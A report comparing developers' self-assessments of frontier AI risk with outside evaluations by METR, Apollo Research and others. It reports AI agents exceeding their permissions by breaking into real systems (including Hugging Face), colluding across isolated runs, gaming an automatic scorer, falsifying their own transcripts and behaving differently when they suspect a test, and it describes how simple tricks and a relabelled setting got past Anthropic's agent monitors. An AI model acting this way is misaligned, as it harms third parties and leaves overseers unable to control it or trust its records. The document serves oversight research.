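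Five of the 16 respondents at first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR considered this a minor issue and saw no sign of strong pressure in summaries of the conversations. But following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey even without pressure, because a person who ticked "unlikely" by mistake is not asked to reconsider. The wording may also have biased answers in the same direction, since the table containing the key question was about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

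One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic still wrote that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, because it thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. The accurate result was fifteen noes, some of them after a follow-up, and one missing answer. One missing answer hardly changes the result, but the mistake favoured the conclusion Anthropic was defending, and readers of the report had no way to notice it.

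METR found the evidence inadequate and said that, from that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

The fourth review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was lighter and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from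 the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### Right conclusions from weak evidence

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk in all four reviews and mostly criticized the evidence. Its agreement doesn't establish that Anthropic assesses itself well, because an assessment can reach the right conclusion from poor evidence. In each review, METR also based its agreement partly on something other than Anthropic's assessment of the model's intentions and safeguards.

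| Review | METR's view of the risk | Further grounds for that view |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Low | Experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities |
| March 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Weeks of public use without major incidents |
| May 2026 | Very low | METR's own tests and months of public use |
| October 2026 | Low | The models' limited abilities |

A developer must decide whether to release a model before seeing how it behaves after release, and can't keep relying on models' limited abilities as they improve. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of models are dangerous in a particular way, and that a weak assessment passes 95% of the safe models and half of the dangerous ones. About 2.7% of the models that pass are dangerous. A strong assessment that passes only 5% of the dangerous models would reduce that share to 0.3%, but nobody would notice the difference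 over a handful of models. If 30% of more capable models are dangerous, the share among those that pass rises to 18% with the weak assessment but only 2% with the strong one.

METR's agreement does not prove the assessment correct either, because much of what METR knew came from Anthropic and it could not always check that information. In 2025, for example, it could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation had gone into Opus 4.

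A fifth review comes closer to disputing a conclusion. In its August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's progress, the point at which it thinks self-improving AI may start to become a problem. It was less confident about this than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In November, METR, which had extensive access to non-public data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, the weak evidence that METR had criticised in May had begun to matter, since the threshold is useful only if someone notices soon after a model crosses it.

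### A separate reviewer inside the company

A company can also ask employees who did not write an assessment to review it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with two reviews, one by METR and one by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. Both sets of reviewers endorsed the assessed level of risk but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the criticism. They substantially revised their account of how sabotage might happen, and the exercise contributed to changes in Anthropic's training that were intended to make models' reasoning easier to monitor.

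Internal reviewers did not write the work they review, but their pay and careers depend on the company. The company can show them material it would hesitate to send outside, and they know enough to recognise when an argument leaves out an inconvenient experiment. They are well placed to catch overconfident reasoning and missing steps. However, they are less likely to question what everyone at the company takes for granted, and they may find it awkward to delay a release their colleagues have worked on for months.

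The mistaken answer about training pressure came to light while both reviews were under way, after METR asked for details. The episode shows that a company's false statement about its own training can go uncorrected until someone asks for the evidence behind it. METR does not say whether the internal team had raised the same point, so we can't conclude that insiders would have missed the error.

A reviewer who only reads a company's written report, whether internal or external, will not easily catch a fault that the company has not noticed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter, and it revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk as a result. To find a gap like that, a reviewer has to test the safeguard as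 well as read its description.

Publishing the internal review lets readers compare it with the outside review and see which problems only one of them found. It also prevents the company from quietly dropping the criticism.

### Grading with the company's own models

Developers often use their own models as judges. The tests of Opus 4.6 included honeypots in which the model acted as a monitor and could overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Anthropic saw nothing concerning, but Claude Opus 4.5 did much of the grading, so the misbehaving agent, the monitor and the judge were all Claude models.

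That arrangement could let the judge favour a model from its own family, but METR's main worry about these tests was that Opus 4.6 would recognise the scenarios as artificial. Using an unrelated judge would not solve that problem, so a developer needs to check the judge and the realism of the scenarios separately.

In its 2025 review, METR suggested testing the judge by running the monitors on incidents that people had already identified, or on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and measuring how much they catch. This gives a miss rate, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour the researchers thought to include.

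A grader might also record a wrong verdict on purpose. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, in a study published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describe simulations in which frontier models mislabelled transcripts to influence later events. The simulations do not show that the graders in Anthropic's real tests do this. If one did, a person who checked only the transcripts it had flagged would miss those it had deliberately left unflagged.

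Anthropic's August report has a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model can find contradictions in a 186-page document quickly and cheaply, which is a good reason to ask for its review. But the review is closer to careful proofreading than to a second opinion, because the risk being assessed is that Claude might be untrustworthy.

### How other companies compare

The public record on other developers is thinner. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR asked it to confirm a list of assumptions. METR later sent Anthropic a similar list, which covered, for example, whether the company had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability, and whether METR could see the model's raw reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers increased its confidence that its test results were not misleading. The answers helped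 METR interpret its own tests, but they show little about how well OpenAI judges its own evidence.

Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot study in February and March 2026. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR investigated the risk itself, whereas in its reviews of Anthropic it had examined an argument the company had already written. The pilot is therefore better evidence about the risk across the industry than about the quality of each company's self-assessment.

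A company that sets out its argument in detail, and lets an outsider publish objections to it, makes its errors easier to find, so this record doesn't show that Anthropic's evidence is worse than its competitors'. METR could identify the missing survey answer because Anthropic had described the survey and then answered questions about it. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks the whole industry falls short. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

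### What insiders do better

Despite these weaknesses, some faults are much easier to find from the inside. Staff know how they trained a model, which earlier versions behaved strangely and which safeguards are only half finished. They can also test a model that outsiders may not know exists. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that its employees were heavily using an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE reports that they used the unreleased model to write software and generate training data. Such use could cause harm before a public release, so an outside test timed for the release would come too late. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) accordingly favours periodic assessments of a whole company over assessments of one model when it goes public.

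Insiders are also faster than outside reviewers. METR began its first official review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October. Its later review of the automated research section of an Anthropic report took more than seven weeks from the first shared document to the version it sent Anthropic on 27 April 2026. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the report did not cover.

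The developer can also act on what it finds. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal evaluations found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. An outside evaluator with the same results could only have recommended a pause.

Companies do not always grade themselves generously, either. In August Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the security incidents. Anthropic's document also covers other problems, which Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. They include agents with unmonitored access to sensitive resources, and training that exposed the chain of thought to a good deal of grading pressure. METR's question had uncovered that kind of pressure in 2025. By 2026 Anthropic was reporting it without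 an outsider having to uncover it first, but had not prevented it.

A developer can keep the advantages of testing its own models while giving up some of its discretion. Before testing begins, it can write down which results would worry it, how many runs it will make and how it will treat missing answers, and give that plan to an outside evaluator. It can then report every version it tested. METR recommended something similar in 2025 when it asked Anthropic to make more predictions about a model's performance in advance. This approach takes little effort and doesn't require giving outsiders access to the model, but it can't help with dangers nobody thought to include in the plan.

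## What outside evaluators found that developers had missed

In the clearest documented case of a developer missing a serious failure in its own tests, an outside evaluator helped uncover the failure before it had begun to investigate.

### The break-in that Anthropic's first search missed

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three break-ins by Claude models. It refers to a similar disclosure by OpenAI nine days earlier, which may have prompted Anthropic's search.

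In the tests, Claude had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but the outside partner that built the tests had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were roughly 141,000 of them and it wanted to disclose quickly.

That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic found the gap in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The search that followed covered 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as the first, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. It found no further case as serious.

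Anthropic's own staff found the fourth incident before METR had examined the evidence, so the discovery did not come from METR's independent judgement. Having to prepare for METR probably helped. People searching for incidents can stop once they have found some, but if they have to hand over the relevant transcripts, they must work out which ones are relevant, and they know that the recipient may notice a gap. An internal auditor with the same powers might have had the same effect, and Anthropic might have discovered the gap anyway, since it was still investigating the first three incidents.

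Anthropic also corrected its explanation of the incidents without waiting for METR's findings. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the systems it was attacking were simulated. Researchers later re-ran Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the target was real hardly changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

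One of Anthropic's newer automatic monitors made a similar mistake when the company tested it on the Mythos 5 transcript. Based on the model's reasoning, the monitor concluded that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

An outside evaluation of Mythos 5 before its release had not revealed the problem either. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick estimate of the limits of the model's abilities. It noticed that the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions, but was not testing whether Mythos 5 would attack a real company. Anthropic's own pre-release audit did look for misbehaviour, but gave no warning of anything this severe. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. To find the problem, an outside evaluator would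 also have needed to think of that exercise.

### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, was the first to report the other major incident of that summer. It announced in mid-July that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its servers. It did not yet know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

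The agents came from an OpenAI security test called ExploitGym, which asks a model to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI had seen several warning signs before the attack. Its technical report on the incident describes them:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
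- On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. The leaders handling the incident did not grasp the significance of the message board, and security tests resumed on 7 July.

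OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Its staff had seen parts of the problem but underestimated how serious they were. An outsider might have taken the message board more seriously because they had no test to finish, but only if someone had shown it to them. Hugging Face didn't depend on OpenAI for evidence because the agents had attacked Hugging Face's own servers. This kind of independence exposes failures very effectively, but only after they have caused harm.

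### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI then invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. By then the attack was widely known, and OpenAI had spoken publicly about the message boards. The researchers' task was to explain what the agents had done and why.

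Outside evaluators found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, and they had already found other ways to produce the secret codes. But they believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained illegitimately, so they attacked largely to learn how the scorer worked.

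OpenAI (2026) had given a simpler explanation on 21 July, writing that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had broken in to get the answers. Its fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), appeared on the same day as METR's account and was much closer to it.

| Question | OpenAI, 21 July | Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | OpenAI, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
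| What did the agents want? | Solutions to the test | Mainly information about the scorer, but also solutions | Solutions, and in many cases a way to satisfy the scorer |
| How did they cooperate? | Not discussed | Hundreds worked on shared projects, some at the expense of their own tasks | They divided the work and adopted one another's goals |
| How did the behaviour arise in training? | Not discussed | Outside the agreed scope | Complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during training |

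The disagreement over motive affects the remedy. Restricting access to the answers would deter an agent that wants answers, but not one that already has the answer and wants to know how it will be scored. OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its code, so the agents could have submitted the codes they had and received full marks.

METR's evidence on motive suggests that OpenAI's first explanation was more incomplete than wrong, though the evidence is far from exact. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When limited to one primary motive per agent, it selected the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check these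 classifications closely, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

The similarity of the two August accounts is weak evidence that both are right. OpenAI says METR's work informed its own analysis, and METR worked from data that OpenAI supplied and revised its drafts after feedback from OpenAI.

The amount of data the researchers had made a large difference. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, during which it provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On a second visit, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those to a transcript in their set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then invited the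 researchers back a third time and gave them a set that they estimate covers a little over 90%.

The evaluators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent had replaced the command it appeared to run, or the result, with something else. All the cases they found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But transcripts are the main evidence evaluators use to reconstruct what an agent did. If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, it would have missed the falsification despite being just as independent.

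The researchers were also less independent of the system than their affiliations suggest. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they used agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that the analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent-looking description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. Without a second analysis by an unrelated model, it is hard to tell how much of this leniency came from the shared model and how much from poor judgement.

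OpenAI's account included information that METR's could not, particularly about training. It also reported that before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the intended weakness. If that estimate also holds for the tasks, about 270 to 360 of them cannot be solved as intended, so models must have scored correct answers on at least 70 of these by some unintended route. The estimate may be too high, but a scorer that checks only the final code would count such cheating as success. An evaluator could check for it by reading the successful transcripts as carefully as the failed ones.

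### Findings by a government institute

On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic also tested the model, and in both tests it ran without its usual security safeguards.

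Anthropic had disclosed its own Mythos 5 incident five days earlier, so the institute was not the first to report this behaviour in the model. But all of Anthropic's incidents involved the same partner and the same kind of misconfiguration. Another case, from a different organisation's test in which internet access was intended, makes it harder to attribute the behaviour to one faulty setup.

The institute had also measured the abilities that made the Hugging Face attack possible. OpenAI's July statement cites the institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are increasingly able to carry out long, complex attacks on computer networks. Such a test can show that a model is capable of an attack, but not whether it will attack a real company without being told to, which was the failure OpenAI had missed.

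The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 says that it found ways past the misuse safeguards of every system it had tested, though some newer systems took far more expert effort. Developers often invite this work because they expect it to find weaknesses. The results show that safeguards that had passed a company's own checks could still fail against skilled outsiders, but not whether a company team with as much time would have found the same weaknesses.

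### Competitors testing each other

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. In most respects, o3 behaved as well as or better than the Claude models. Most models from both companies flattered users or went along with their delusions to some extent, with o3 the main exception.

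When OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, both models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they generally did less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini against attempts to get around their safety training. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

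A competitor has the expertise to run such tests and has already built many of its own. It also gains if the other company looks bad, which gives it a reason to search hard for faults but could also lead it to choose tests on which its own models do well. Even if it doesn't intend this, its tests will tend to favour its own models, because a company usually trains its models to correct the faults that its tests reveal. Anthropic's praise of o3 is therefore more credible than criticism of the same model would have been. When two companies test each other, however, each also has a reason to be lenient, because it knows that the other is preparing a report on it.

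The exercise is weaker evidence that developers had missed these faults. OpenAI, for example, had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering, months before Anthropic reported on flattery. A competitor's results can show how serious a known problem is relative to the same problem in other companies' models, and can make it harder to play down. Counting these faults as missed would require knowing what each developer had already found in private.

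### Wider evidence on who tests for what

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers published when releasing models with 183 evaluations published after release. They also interviewed developers. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. But only developers could give authoritative information about things like the origin of training data and the cost of training.

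This suggests that outsiders examine areas that companies neglect, at least in public, but it does not measure how many faults either group missed. A company may test for bias and fail to publish the results. Social impact testing also differs from the security testing that exposed the break-ins, and outsiders can study biased answers through an ordinary account much more easily than a company's internal agents.

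Some outsiders find faults without setting out to evaluate anything. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that these people often have no clear way to report what they find and may fear legal action or losing their accounts. It proposes standard flaw reports, programmes at AI companies that accept them and protect researchers acting in good faith, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. Software companies have long had similar arrangements for security holes. Sharing reports matters because a weakness in one company's model often appears in others. The paper does not count how many flaws go unreported, which would be very hard to do.

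### The comparison nobody has made

These cases were not a random sample. Most became public because a fault was serious enough to disclose, and developers often decide what outsiders may publish. For example, Anthropic could veto Jurkovic and colleagues' review of its August risk report, though it redacted nothing. Failures that outside evaluators miss are even less likely to become known. METR's June test of Mythos 5 looks incomplete only because Anthropic later published the incident.

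According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. It wants the companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. If the log also recorded who first noticed each incident and who had already tested the model, it would show how often outsiders notice problems before developers do, though it would still omit faults that nobody noticed.

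Timing also makes it hard to tell how much independence matters. METR's researchers already knew what had happened when they studied the Hugging Face attack, while OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge a single alert in June. Anthropic corrected its own July explanation once it had more time. An outsider who arrives later with a narrower question should find things the developer missed, even if independence makes no difference.

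To isolate the effect of independence, researchers would have to give an internal and an external team the same model, access, computing budget and time, and keep each team from seeing the other's findings. A separate panel would then decide which reported faults were real, without knowing which team had reported them. No published study appears to have done this for a leading AI model.

Even that design could confuse independence with skill, because one team may simply be better. Two companies could get round this by having each of their teams test both companies' models:

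home advantage = ½ × [(*A*ₐ − *B*ₐ) + (*B*ᵦ − *A*ᵦ)]

Here *A* and *B* are the numbers of faults found by the two companies' teams, and the subscripts a and β mark company A's model and company B's. Suppose team A finds 30 faults in its own model and 24 in company B's, while team B finds 20 in company A's model and 26 in its own. The home advantage is ½ × [(30 − 20) + (26 − 24)] = 6, so on average a company's own team finds six more faults than the other company's team. Team A's greater overall skill cancels out. A negative result would mean that the outside team finds more on average.

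The 2025 exercise came fairly close to this design, since each company ran tests on its own models as well as the other's. But the companies did not use the same tests or count confirmed faults the same way. A proper version would also need several teams and models, because a difference of six faults between two pairs of teams could easily be luck.

Even with equal access, the people who trained the model would know it better than outsiders, so any difference between the teams' results would reflect both that knowledge and any reluctance to find fault. Adding an internal team that has been told outsiders will later check its work could help separate the two. If this team finds more than an ordinary internal team, the prospect of outside scrutiny is helping it find more, as it seems to have done when Anthropic assembled its transcripts for METR. If it finds as much as the external team, a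 company could get much of the benefit of external evaluation by having outsiders check a random sample of its evaluations, which would cost far less than repeating them all.

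## How much access an outside evaluator needs

An evaluator that keeps its distance from a developer feels less pressure to be lenient, but it also knows less about the system. Both affect how many faults it reports:

share of faults reported = share the evaluator can see × share of those it recognises and reports

Suppose, for illustration, that an outside laboratory with an ordinary account can see 30% of a system's faults and reports 95% of those, or about 29% of all the faults. An evaluator inside the company might see 80% and dismiss a quarter of those because it has come to trust the staff's explanations, but it would still report 60% of all the faults. The laboratory would report more only if the inside evaluator dismissed more than about 64% of the faults it saw.

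Nobody has measured these shares for real evaluators, and they must vary with the kind of fault. Anyone with an ordinary account could discover that a medical model fails to send certain patients to hospital, so an outside evaluator is at little disadvantage in finding that kind of fault. But an outsider has almost no chance of discovering that a company's monitors ignore some of its own AI agents.

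### From the public product to the model's internals

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells it, and how much time it has. They use the first two to define three levels:

- **AL1:** the evaluator sends requests and reads the replies (black-box access), with minimal information about the model.
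- **AL2:** the evaluator also gets a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words (grey-box access), and substantial information.
- **AL3:** the evaluator can examine all the internals and train the model further (white-box access), with comprehensive information.

They suggest that AL1 might suit a minor update and AL3 a very large increase in ability. These levels help companies and evaluators state what they have agreed on, but each level contains several steps that expose different faults.

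An evaluator with access only to the public product can find faults that ordinary users would encounter, but only after release. Filters may also hide what the model can do, and usage limits may prevent enough runs for a reliable result. Early access to the API allows testing before release, but often leaves little time for it. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

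Short tests tend to underestimate a model's ability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests in which the UK institute raised the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million tokens.

Testing a version of the model without safeguards helps an evaluator tell whether the model cannot do something dangerous or merely refuses. The evaluator can see what a user could get by defeating the safeguards, and can compare this version with the normal one to measure how much protection they provide. Companies guard the version without safeguards partly because it is the one criminals would most want.

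Seeing a model's reasoning can change how an evaluator interprets a good result. Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so its answers gave little sign of deliberate underperformance. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. An evaluator who saw only the answers could not have known that the model might have behaved well because it suspected a test.

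Access to an AI agent's reasoning also helps the automatic monitors that watch it for harmful actions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found this access raised the monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) mainly argues that a model can suspect it is being tested without saying so in its reasoning. When Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos Preview, it found unvoiced awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for voiced awareness. An outside evaluator without access to internal states would have seen only the 0.8%.

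A model's awareness of being evaluated matters only if it changes behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed thoughts about being evaluated, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts. In the first experiment, an ordinary test would have recorded little more than half of the misbehaviour that appeared once those thoughts were removed. Editing a model's reasoning is artificial and could affect its behaviour in other ways, but the two edits moved the rate in opposite directions, as expected if awareness were the cause.

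Evaluators with ordinary API access cannot run this experiment. They also cannot suppress the internal signals linked to awareness, as Anthropic did in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, where suppression increased some kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo Research therefore asks that outsiders get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that such access is unnecessary. Apollo would benefit from this rule, but the o3 results are a good reason to adopt it for tests of deception. They don't show that evaluators of medical advice need the same access.

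### Faults outside the finished model

Full access to a finished model doesn't show an evaluator how its behaviour developed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing final versions could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Versions saved during training can show such behaviour developing. For example, during one stretch of o3's training, the rate at which the model said it suspected a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may later stop writing such thoughts down, and an evaluator who receives only the final version would then find nothing unusual in its reasoning.

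Training records can also reveal the cause of a problem. Anthropic found that a technical error had put grading pressure on a model's chain of thought in 8% of training episodes. An outsider would struggle to infer this from the model's replies.

Other faults lie in the company's systems, not in the model. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the monitors on its internal agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing a single setting removed that label. A bug also left helper agents' requests unmonitored, and simple tricks got past the monitors even when the monitors' instructions warned of the attack. METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

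This pilot is good evidence that access exposes faults, because Charnock and colleagues report that several of the weaknesses were previously unknown. It is weaker evidence that independence helps, since an Anthropic employee with the same skills and time might also have found them.

Conversations with staff reveal things nobody has written down, such as which safeguard people privately distrust. They also help an evaluator understand the other evidence. At OpenAI, for example, METR's team had to ask how the company had put together the transcripts it supplied. But employees may censor themselves in front of an evaluator or move a discussion to a channel the evaluator can't see, so what they say should be checked against logs and live systems.

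### What METR could learn through an interface

METR's June 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5 shows the limits of working from outside. METR had API access and a small amount of additional information from Anthropic. On 38 software tasks, Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, and it solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. On a separate, open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

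The tasks did not provide the upper bound METR wanted on the model's abilities. To set one, an evaluator needs tasks that the model fails even with good tools and many attempts, because a success shows only that the model is at least that capable. METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to set an upper bound by testing alone.

METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Its conclusion also drew on trends in earlier models and on what Anthropic had told it, so even as an outside evaluator it relied partly on the company's word.

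METR later gained much deeper access, which let it study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. No set of software tasks could answer that question, because the answer depends on how staff use the models day to day. METR used this access in its November review, where it questioned Anthropic's view of its early warning threshold. The June and November findings do not contradict each other, since they concern different questions and partly different evidence.

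METR had deep access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the public version had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were still significantly uncertain.

### What companies pledged and what they granted

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the full pledge, under which the evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

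Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That description doesn't specify how much access evaluators get, so a company could arguably honour the accord while falling well short of the chief executives' promises.

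Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices. They have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

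In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects the terms for Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models.

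| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Access | Main limit on scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Internal tools roughly on a par with Anthropic's risk teams | Six people for the whole company |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training versions and data, monitoring systems, some researchers | Access only to what the agreed questions need |
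| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records | One training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems that arise during training | Model internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts | OpenAI decides on requests for more |

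Anthropic's arrangement comes close to its pledge, at least on paper, but OpenAI's falls well short of the "employee level" access Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive, and Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment, but finds it plausible that the company has met the White House accord, which is the promise OpenAI cites.

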